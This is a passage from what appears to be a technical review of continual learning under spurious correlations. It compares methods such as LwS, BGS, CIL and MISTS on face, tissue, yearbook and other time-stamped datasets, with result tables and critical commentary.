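| Method of Jeon and colleagues | 19.4 / 62.3 | 13.4 / 57.5 | 54.4 / 86.4 |
| BPA with replay | 16.0 / 60.9 | 11.4 / 58.2 | 65.3 / 88.9 |
| ClusterFix with replay | 17.8 / 61.6 | 19.8 / 62.6 | 55.9 / 86.5 |
| LwS | 58.8 / 71.4 | 50.9 / 70.7 | 80.4 / 92.5 |
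| BGS, with group labels | 55.7 / 74.6 | 56.6 / 76.5 | 77.6 / 91.9 |

LwS did far better than every other method that doesn't use group labels. It matched or slightly beat BGS on the worst group in two of the three streams, although BGS had higher average accuracy on both face datasets. Not needing group labels helps when the shortcut is unknown or privacy rules prevent recording it.

On the faces, though, LwS scored only 51% to 59% on the worst group, where guessing would score 50%. The other methods scored very low, which suggests that they relied on gender, though forgetting could also have lowered their scores.

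### Why memory matters most

The ablations compare loss-based selection with a random memory in otherwise identical versions of LwS. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Memory | Faces 1 | Faces 2 | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 images, random | 14.1 | 18.7 | 41.4 |
| 256 images, by loss | 36.3 | 51.6 | 79.4 |
| 1,024 images, random | 17.9 | 20.5 | 55.8 |
| 1,024 images, by loss | 57.0 | 53.4 | 80.4 |

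Choosing images by loss improved worst-group performance by 25 to 39 points with the larger memory. Even 256 images chosen this way did better than 1,024 chosen at random. Adaptive cluster weights helped less, adding two to six points over fixed ones, and storing the old cluster outputs added one to three. With a random memory, LwS did about as well on the face images as ClusterFix with replay.

Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping minority examples. Capitani and colleagues did not test the loss-based memory with plain replay, so it is unclear whether the clusters are necessary. Within LwS, the cluster loss does help to set the weights, since raising γ from 0 to 1 increased worst-group accuracy on the first set of faces from 47.6% to 58.3%.

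Using too many bins can lower accuracy because each bin has fewer memory slots. On the same faces, four bins gave 61.6% and 32 gave 50.4%. Accuracy also depends on the pretrained network. With two forms of pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, worst-group accuracy on the second set of faces was only 36.0% and 32.8%, well above DER++ but worse than guessing.

The researchers also varied the strength of the correlation. As it increased, joint training lost accuracy, while the accuracy of LwS changed much less. The loss under joint training means that gender was an ordinary spurious feature rather than a local one.

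### Worst cases over altered images

Another method with a similar name has a different aim. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Task-free Continual Learning by Distributionally Robust Memory Evolution*, use worst-case training to stop a network from memorising its buffer. They minimise the largest expected loss over a set P of distributions close to that of the stored data:

minimise over θ: max_{μ∈P} E_μ[L(θ; x, y)]

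Before each update, the method alters a batch of stored images in five small steps that tend to raise the loss. One version adds random noise to keep the images varied, and another pushes similar images apart. A further term keeps the altered images' gradients close to those of the originals. The network trains on the altered images, and the originals stay in memory.

Here the worst case is a harder version of the stored images, whereas in GroupDRO it is an existing group. Altering the images does not change how many minority examples the buffer contains. The procedure could reduce reliance on colour by accident, since changing an image's colour is an effective way to raise the loss of a model that relies on colour, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

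They aimed to reduce forgetting. The best version raised the accuracy of plain replay from 33.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.8% to 27.6% on Mini-ImageNet, another set of photographs. It also improved resistance to images deliberately altered to cause errors, though accuracy under one strong attack on CIFAR-10 rose only from 2.0% to 8.2%. None of these tests had a known spurious feature, so they did not measure reliance on one.

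### Weighting examples for fairness

Research on fairness treats a similar problem when the groups are demographic. Park and Kim (2024), in *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*, start from the observation that a new task can damage one group's performance more than another's. Their method predicts the loss of each group G after an update:

new loss(G) ≈ old loss(G) − η ∇L(G) · (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ∇L(dᵢ)

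Each of the n examples dᵢ in the current task has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Opposing gradients raise a group's loss, as they do when old and new examples interfere. A linear program finds the weights that minimise the predicted differences between groups plus a multiple of the loss on the current task. In practice most weights are close to 0 or 1, so the method mostly selects which new examples to use.

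One test used five tasks made from digits whose background colour correlates with their class. The fairness gap in the table is the average difference between a group's accuracy and the accuracy of its whole class.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Fairness gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 44.9 | 1.6 |
| WA, the most accurate existing continual method | 91.6 | 14.0 |
| Their method without weighting | 91.0 | 12.6 |
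| Their method | 90.9 | 11.9 |
| Joint training | 94.4 | 10.8 |

Fine-tuning had the smallest gap but by far the lowest accuracy, and a model that completely forgets old classes fails equally on all their groups. Weighting reduced the gap by 0.7 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Both the weighted and unweighted versions stored 32 examples per group, so the unweighted version already had most of the method's advantage over WA.

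There is less evidence from language models. Park and Kim also applied their method to BERT, an early language model, using biographies in which gender correlates with occupation. They report a better balance of accuracy and fairness than existing methods. Lee and colleagues measured bias transfer on text but did not test GroupDRO or BGS on it.

### A newer comparison with balanced memory

BGS is still used as a baseline. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) compares it with a method that rewards the network during training for basing its predictions on image regions that show features of the class. A language model lists visual features of each class, such as a curved beak, and a segmentation model finds them in the stored images.

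On the noisy images from the bias-transfer study, this method reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for BGS and 48.5% for BiasPruner, which removes units associated with spurious features. On photographs of skin conditions, where skin tone is the spurious feature, it reached 60.5%, compared with 56.9% for BGS and 58.1% for BiasPruner. Its improvement over BGS is useful because it needs no group labels.

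These scores do not show that it relies less on the spurious features, because Elisha and colleagues report accuracy on the two datasets but neither BMR nor worst-group accuracy. Their network had also trained on ImageNet, the source of the noisy images, before the stream began. The added noise covers the whole picture, including the beak, so a network that focuses on the right region can still use the noise.

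## Invariance and worst-group methods on time-stamped data

Most of the experiments so far had ready-made environments, such as the 80% and 90% versions of the coloured digits. Real records often have only a date. American high-school yearbook photographs, for example, run from 1930 to 2013, and hair and clothing change gradually. To apply an invariance penalty or GroupDRO to such data, someone has to decide where one environment ends and the next begins.

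### Cutting time into windows

The usual solution is to split the data into time windows and treat each window as an environment. If a spurious correlation drifts, its strength should differ between windows, and a penalty can detect the difference. However, the boundaries are arbitrary, and windows can be too long or too short.

The table uses a worked example of 50,000 coloured digits, in which colour's agreement with the label rises steadily from 80% to 90% while shape's agreement stays at 75%. It gives 1,000 times the expected variance of each rule's measured error rate across windows. The last column gives the weight that a variance penalty needs before shape beats colour. With the two original environments, that weight was 40.

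| Windows | Images per window | Variance, colour | Variance, shape | Penalty weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 160 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 123 |
| 100 | 500 | 1.08 | 0.37 | 140 |
| 500 | 100 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 442 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.36 | 3.75 | none works |

With two windows, each averages over half the drift, so colour's agreement is 82.5% in one and 87.5% in the other. Shorter windows capture more of the drift but contain fewer images, so chance adds more to the measured variance. Chance affects shape more than colour, because shape's 25% error rate fluctuates more than colour's 15%. With 1,000 windows, shape looks less stable than colour, so raising the penalty weight pushes the model further towards colour.

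Badly chosen windows can hide a change completely. If colour's agreement with the label alternated between 80% and 90% every year and each window covered two years, every window would average 85%. Splitting the data into windows also discards their order, since the penalty treats adjacent windows as no more alike than windows 40 years apart.

### The Wild-Time benchmark

In 2022, Yao and colleagues released Wild-Time, a benchmark for gradual change over time. Its tasks are to predict gender from yearbook photographs, land use from satellite images, topics from news headlines, subject areas from research paper titles, and death or readmission from intensive-care records.

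The Wild-Time benchmark has two evaluation protocols. Eval-Fix trains a model on data from before a set date and tests it on later data. Eval-Stream moves through the data in order and, at each time step, tests the current model on the next few steps. Yao and colleagues used Eval-Fix as their main protocol because it is simple, but they consider Eval-Stream more realistic for some applications.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024), which reuses Wild-Time's methods on tabular data, describes how the benchmark adapted CORAL and IRM. Both methods slide a window along the stream and treat each window as a separate domain. If a ten-year window moves forward one year at a time, neighbouring windows share nine years, so they differ less than non-overlapping blocks would. Wild-Time's temporal version of GroupDRO uses periods of time as its groups. This is a form of grouping by environment, which left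 colour the better predictor in the earlier worked example.

*Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reprints the benchmark's results for the yearbook photographs. The models were trained on photographs from 1930 to 1970 and tested on later ones. The table gives accuracy in the worst test period, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Type of method | Method | Worst-period accuracy (%) |
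|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ERM | 63.1 |
| Invariance | CORAL | 68.5 |
| Invariance | IRM | 59.3 |
| Worst group | GroupDRO | 61.0 |
| Continual learning | Fine-tuning | 69.6 |
| Continual learning | A-GEM (limits updates that harm stored examples) | 67.1 |
| Continual learning | EWC | 66.6 |
| Continual learning | Synaptic intelligence (a weight penalty like EWC's) | 65.2 |

All four continual learning methods beat ERM, while IRM and GroupDRO fell below it. Fine-tuning did best, probably because it trains last on the most recent photographs, which look most like the test photographs, whereas ERM mixes all the years together. The scores may therefore reflect the value of recent data more than differences in reliance on spurious features.

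Across the benchmark, accuracy was on average 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period. None of the methods closed this gap.

### Later comparisons

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, repeated the comparison as a stream on four of the Wild-Time datasets, leaving out the hospital records. At each step t, they tested the model on the next δ steps and averaged the results:

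average accuracy = (1/N) Σₜ Σₖ A(t, t + k), for k = 1, …, δ

A(t, t + k) is the accuracy of the model from step t on data from k steps later, and N is the number of such tests. The tests extended ten years ahead for the yearbooks, six for the satellite images and paper titles, and three for the headlines. No method was consistently best among ERM on all data so far, IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL, EWC, A-GEM and the most recent fine-tuned model.

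This comparison may be a little unfair to IRM, because Madaan and colleagues set its penalty weight to 1. In the two-bit version of the coloured digits, the weight had to exceed about 25 before the model relied on shape over colour. The two weights are not directly comparable, but IRM with a weak penalty behaves much like ERM.

CORAL's good result on the yearbooks also looks fragile. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*, divided a similar set of school portraits into 34 periods and based their comparison methods on Wild-Time's versions. EWC scored 88.7%, ERM 87.9%, IRM 87.2%, CORAL 86.1% and GroupDRO 84.3%. CORAL did worse than ERM, and EWC again beat IRM and GroupDRO, although these are not worst-period scores.

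*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) added a fine-tuning step, with its own weighting of the data, to the Wild-Time methods. On the yearbooks, this improved most of them, including IRM and CORAL, but made little difference to GroupDRO. Training for invariance had apparently not corrected for all of the change over time.

### Why many small environments weaken the penalty

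Lin and colleagues analysed the problem of short windows mathematically. In their simplified case, V-REx has to choose between an invariant feature and a spurious one, with n examples divided equally among m periods. Real differences between the periods add an amount to the spurious feature's penalty that grows in proportion to m. Chance differences add about

m²σ²/n

to the penalty of either feature, where σ² is the variance of the loss on individual examples. As m grows, chance eventually dominates.

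As the number of examples per time window grows, the probability that V-REx chooses the invariant feature approaches one. But once the number of windows, m, exceeds a certain multiple of √n, where n is the number of examples, the probability that it prefers the spurious feature is at least one in four. For 50,000 examples, √n is about 224, though the multiple depends on the data, so this is not a precise limit on the number of windows.

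They also tested this on the original coloured digits by splitting the two environments into more and more pieces without changing the images. With 1,024 pieces of about 49 images each, test accuracy was 51.7% for V-REx and 50.4% for IRMv1.

One possible reason for such scores is that a heavy penalty can favour a model that has learned nothing. A model that gives every image a 50% probability has the same loss on each one, so the variance of its risks is zero however small the pieces of data are. Its IRMv1 penalty is also zero. The measured loss of a model that classifies by shape varies between small pieces, so that model is penalised.

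### Continuous invariance learning

Lin and colleagues avoid windows by reversing the invariance condition. If a feature is invariant, the date gives no further information about the label once the feature is known. It follows that the label gives no further information about the date, given the feature, and continuous invariance learning (CIL) tests this second condition.

CIL trains two extra models to predict the date t. One of them, h, sees only the features Φ(x), while the other, g, also sees the label y. The full objective is

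min over w, Φ and h, max over g:
E[ ℓ(w(Φ(x)), y) + λ{ (t − h(Φ(x)))² − (t − g(Φ(x), y))² } ]

The part in braces measures how much the label helps predict the date. Training adjusts g to maximise this advantage and adjusts the features to remove it.

In the worked example with drifting colour, let time run from 0 to 1. Colour alone does not help predict the date, so the best prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.0833. Adding the label shows whether the two agree. Disagreement is more common early on, so the average date is 0.44 for images where colour and label disagree and 0.51 for the rest. Predicting these averages instead of 0.5 reduces the squared error by about 0.00054, which is colour's penalty. Shape has no penalty, because its agreement with the label does not change over time.

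That penalty is small, so λ has to exceed about 180 to offset colour's ten-point advantage in accuracy. But the estimate uses all 50,000 images, so chance would add only about 0.000003 to the penalty. With 1,000 windows, chance added enough to make shape look worse than colour. Like the drift detector, CIL still needs the spurious relation to change over time.

### Results of continuous invariance learning

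On the coloured digits split into 1,024 pieces, CIL scored 67.2% and the next-best method, IRM games, scored 58.3%. Lin and colleagues then built a version with 1,000 time steps in which colour's reliability changed either linearly or as a sine wave. The table shows accuracies in per cent. The older methods in it used whichever number of windows, from 2 to 16, gave the best result.

| Method | Line: training | Line: test | Sine: training | Sine: test |
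|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 13.5 | 87.3 | 16.1 |
| IRMv1 | 51.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| V-REx | 82.1 | 49.3 | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GroupDRO | 99.2 | 30.3 | 99.2 | 30.2 |
| CIL | 57.4 | 57.2 | 69.8 | 59.5 |

IRMv1 and V-REx had almost the same test score on the straight-line version, but IRMv1 performed at chance even in training. V-REx scored well above chance in training, then dropped 33 points at test, which suggests that it still used colour. GroupDRO memorised almost all of its training images.

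CIL scored 57% in both training and testing on the straight-line version, so it probably ignored colour. But a model that used only shape would score 75%. A model that followed shape on about 29% of the images and guessed on the rest would be expected to score 57%. CIL learned more on the sine version. If colour was about as reliable there as in the original digits, its training and test scores correspond to following shape on 60% of the images and colour on 14%.

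The paper reports that CIL beats every other method by at least 8 and 5 points on the two versions, but its table shows leads of 7.1 and 4.5. CIL's results had standard deviations of 6.9 and 8.7 points over five runs, so its lead on the sine version could well be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues also used three real datasets, with environments defined by the year a house was built, the age of an insurance customer and the time of day on a company's servers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The older methods used fixed segments.

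| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | GroupDRO | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 73.9 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| Insurance fraud | 72.8 | 67.3 | 73.2 | 71.1 | 75.0 |
| Server load | 57.4 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 59.7 | 71.3 |

The server data give the clearest support for invariance, since IRMv1 beat ERM by 9 points and CIL beat ERM by 14, with little variation between runs. These data have 1,440 one-minute environments of 30 examples each, which is the situation CIL was designed for. The models were tested on 10:00 to 15:00 and trained on the rest of the day, so they had seen data from before and after the test period and did not have to predict a period later than their training data.

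CIL's lead is smaller on the house-price and yearbook datasets. On house prices, another method that works without fixed segments scored 77.5%. On the yearbooks, CIL scored 71.2% in the worst period, 1.6 points above fine-tuning.

All these experiments gave CIL the whole training set at once, so they tested using time as an environment but not learning with limited access to past data. On a stream, a batch from a single moment would have only one date, which h and g could both predict perfectly, so the penalty would disappear. A replay buffer that stored each example's date could restore the penalty, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

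### When the true relation changes

A more basic objection is that invariant features may not be enough. Xie and colleagues give the example of a bank predicting which customers will default on a loan. Income and career help predict default, but their relation to it changes as society does. A model restricted to relations that never change would discard this useful information.

They make the argument precise with a simple model. The label y is −1 or +1, and there are two kinds of feature:

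z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²), with μ_c constant
z_t ~ N(y·μ_t, σ_t²), with μ_t changing over time

Their theorem is that, in any period t where μ_t is not zero, some classifier using both kinds of feature has a lower risk than the best classifier using z_c alone, because z_t carries extra information about the label. But the theorem does not show how to find that classifier before labels from period t arrive.

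As another example, suppose there is one feature of each kind, μ_c and both variances equal 1, and μ_t was 1 during training.

| μ_t at test time | Invariant feature only | Both, with old weights | Both, with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% | 87% |
| 0 | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| −1 | 84% | 50% | 92% |

With the old weights, the changing feature helps only while μ_t is above about 0.41. Below that, ignoring the feature is better unless the learner can predict how it will change.

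Xie and colleagues try to make that prediction with a method called MISTS. It uses recurrent networks to separate constant from changing features, and penalises information that the two share. Another recurrent network predicts the next period's classifier from earlier classifiers. They trained on the first half of each sequence of periods, used the next sixth for validation and tested on the last third. The table shows their accuracies in per cent, averaged over four synthetic datasets and three real ones (portraits, traffic-camera images and electricity records).

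| Method | Four synthetic datasets | Three real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.0 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 53.9 | 73.8 |
| CORAL | 53.1 | 73.8 |
| GroupDRO | 53.9 | 72.2 |
| EWC | 55.2 | 72.8 |
| LSSAE (an earlier method for evolving data) | 60.2 | 76.2 |
| MISTS | 64.6 | 76.9 |

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO did no better than ERM on the synthetic data and gained at most half a point on the real data. MISTS gained much more, especially on the synthetic data, where the change follows a simple pattern. Among the real datasets, it beat ERM by 9 points on the traffic images but by about one point or less on the portraits and electricity records.

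These results support modelling change, but give weaker support to the claim that changing features are essential. LSSAE makes its predictions from invariant features with a classifier that adapts over time, and it achieved most of the improvement over ERM. Tests on rotated digits with parts of MISTS removed point the same way:

| Version of MISTS | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 47.5 |
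| Invariant features only | 45.7 |
| Changing features only | 10.2 |
| Both, without the adaptive classifier | 42.1 |

The changing features alone were no more accurate than guessing among ten digits. Adding them to the invariant features raised accuracy by 1.8 points, not much more than the variation between runs, while removing the adaptive classifier lowered it by three times as much. But rotated digits are a poor test of the objection, because a digit's rotation gives little information about which digit it is. A more informative test would use data where the changing features predict the label.

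Defenders of invariance can also reply that change is hard to predict. Madaan and colleagues extrapolated the recent movement of a model's parameters into the future, and this did worse than using the latest model unchanged. When they used future data to choose the size of the step, the best step was often smaller than the recent trend implied, and sometimes went in the opposite direction. This is a reason to doubt that trends in real data are as regular as those in synthetic data, though it does not refute MISTS, which learns to predict features and classifiers from the data.

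Madaan and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee good performance on future data without assumptions about how the data change. Invariance methods, for example, assume that some useful relation will stay constant.

### No labelled spurious features

None of the results on real data in this section measures reliance on a known spurious feature. In the yearbooks, a model might fail because it predicts gender from hair length and fashions change, or because cameras, lighting or printing change.

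Newer work has the same gap. *TIF* (2025) trains detectors for malicious Android apps to learn features that stay stable across periods, by encouraging consistent training for apps of the same class. This is a natural application because malware developers keep changing their apps. But *TIF* attributes these changes to many factors that are not obvious, which makes it hard to label one feature as spurious.

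No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 labels the spurious feature in a real time-stamped stream. The closest is the earlier satellite-image test by Lee and colleagues, which had a known spurious feature but only two tasks.

A practical first step would be to label hair length in a few thousand of the yearbook photographs and report accuracy for each combination of gender and hair length in every decade. If IRM or CIL reduced reliance on hair length, accuracy should rise for short-haired women and long-haired men, even if the overall average hardly changed.
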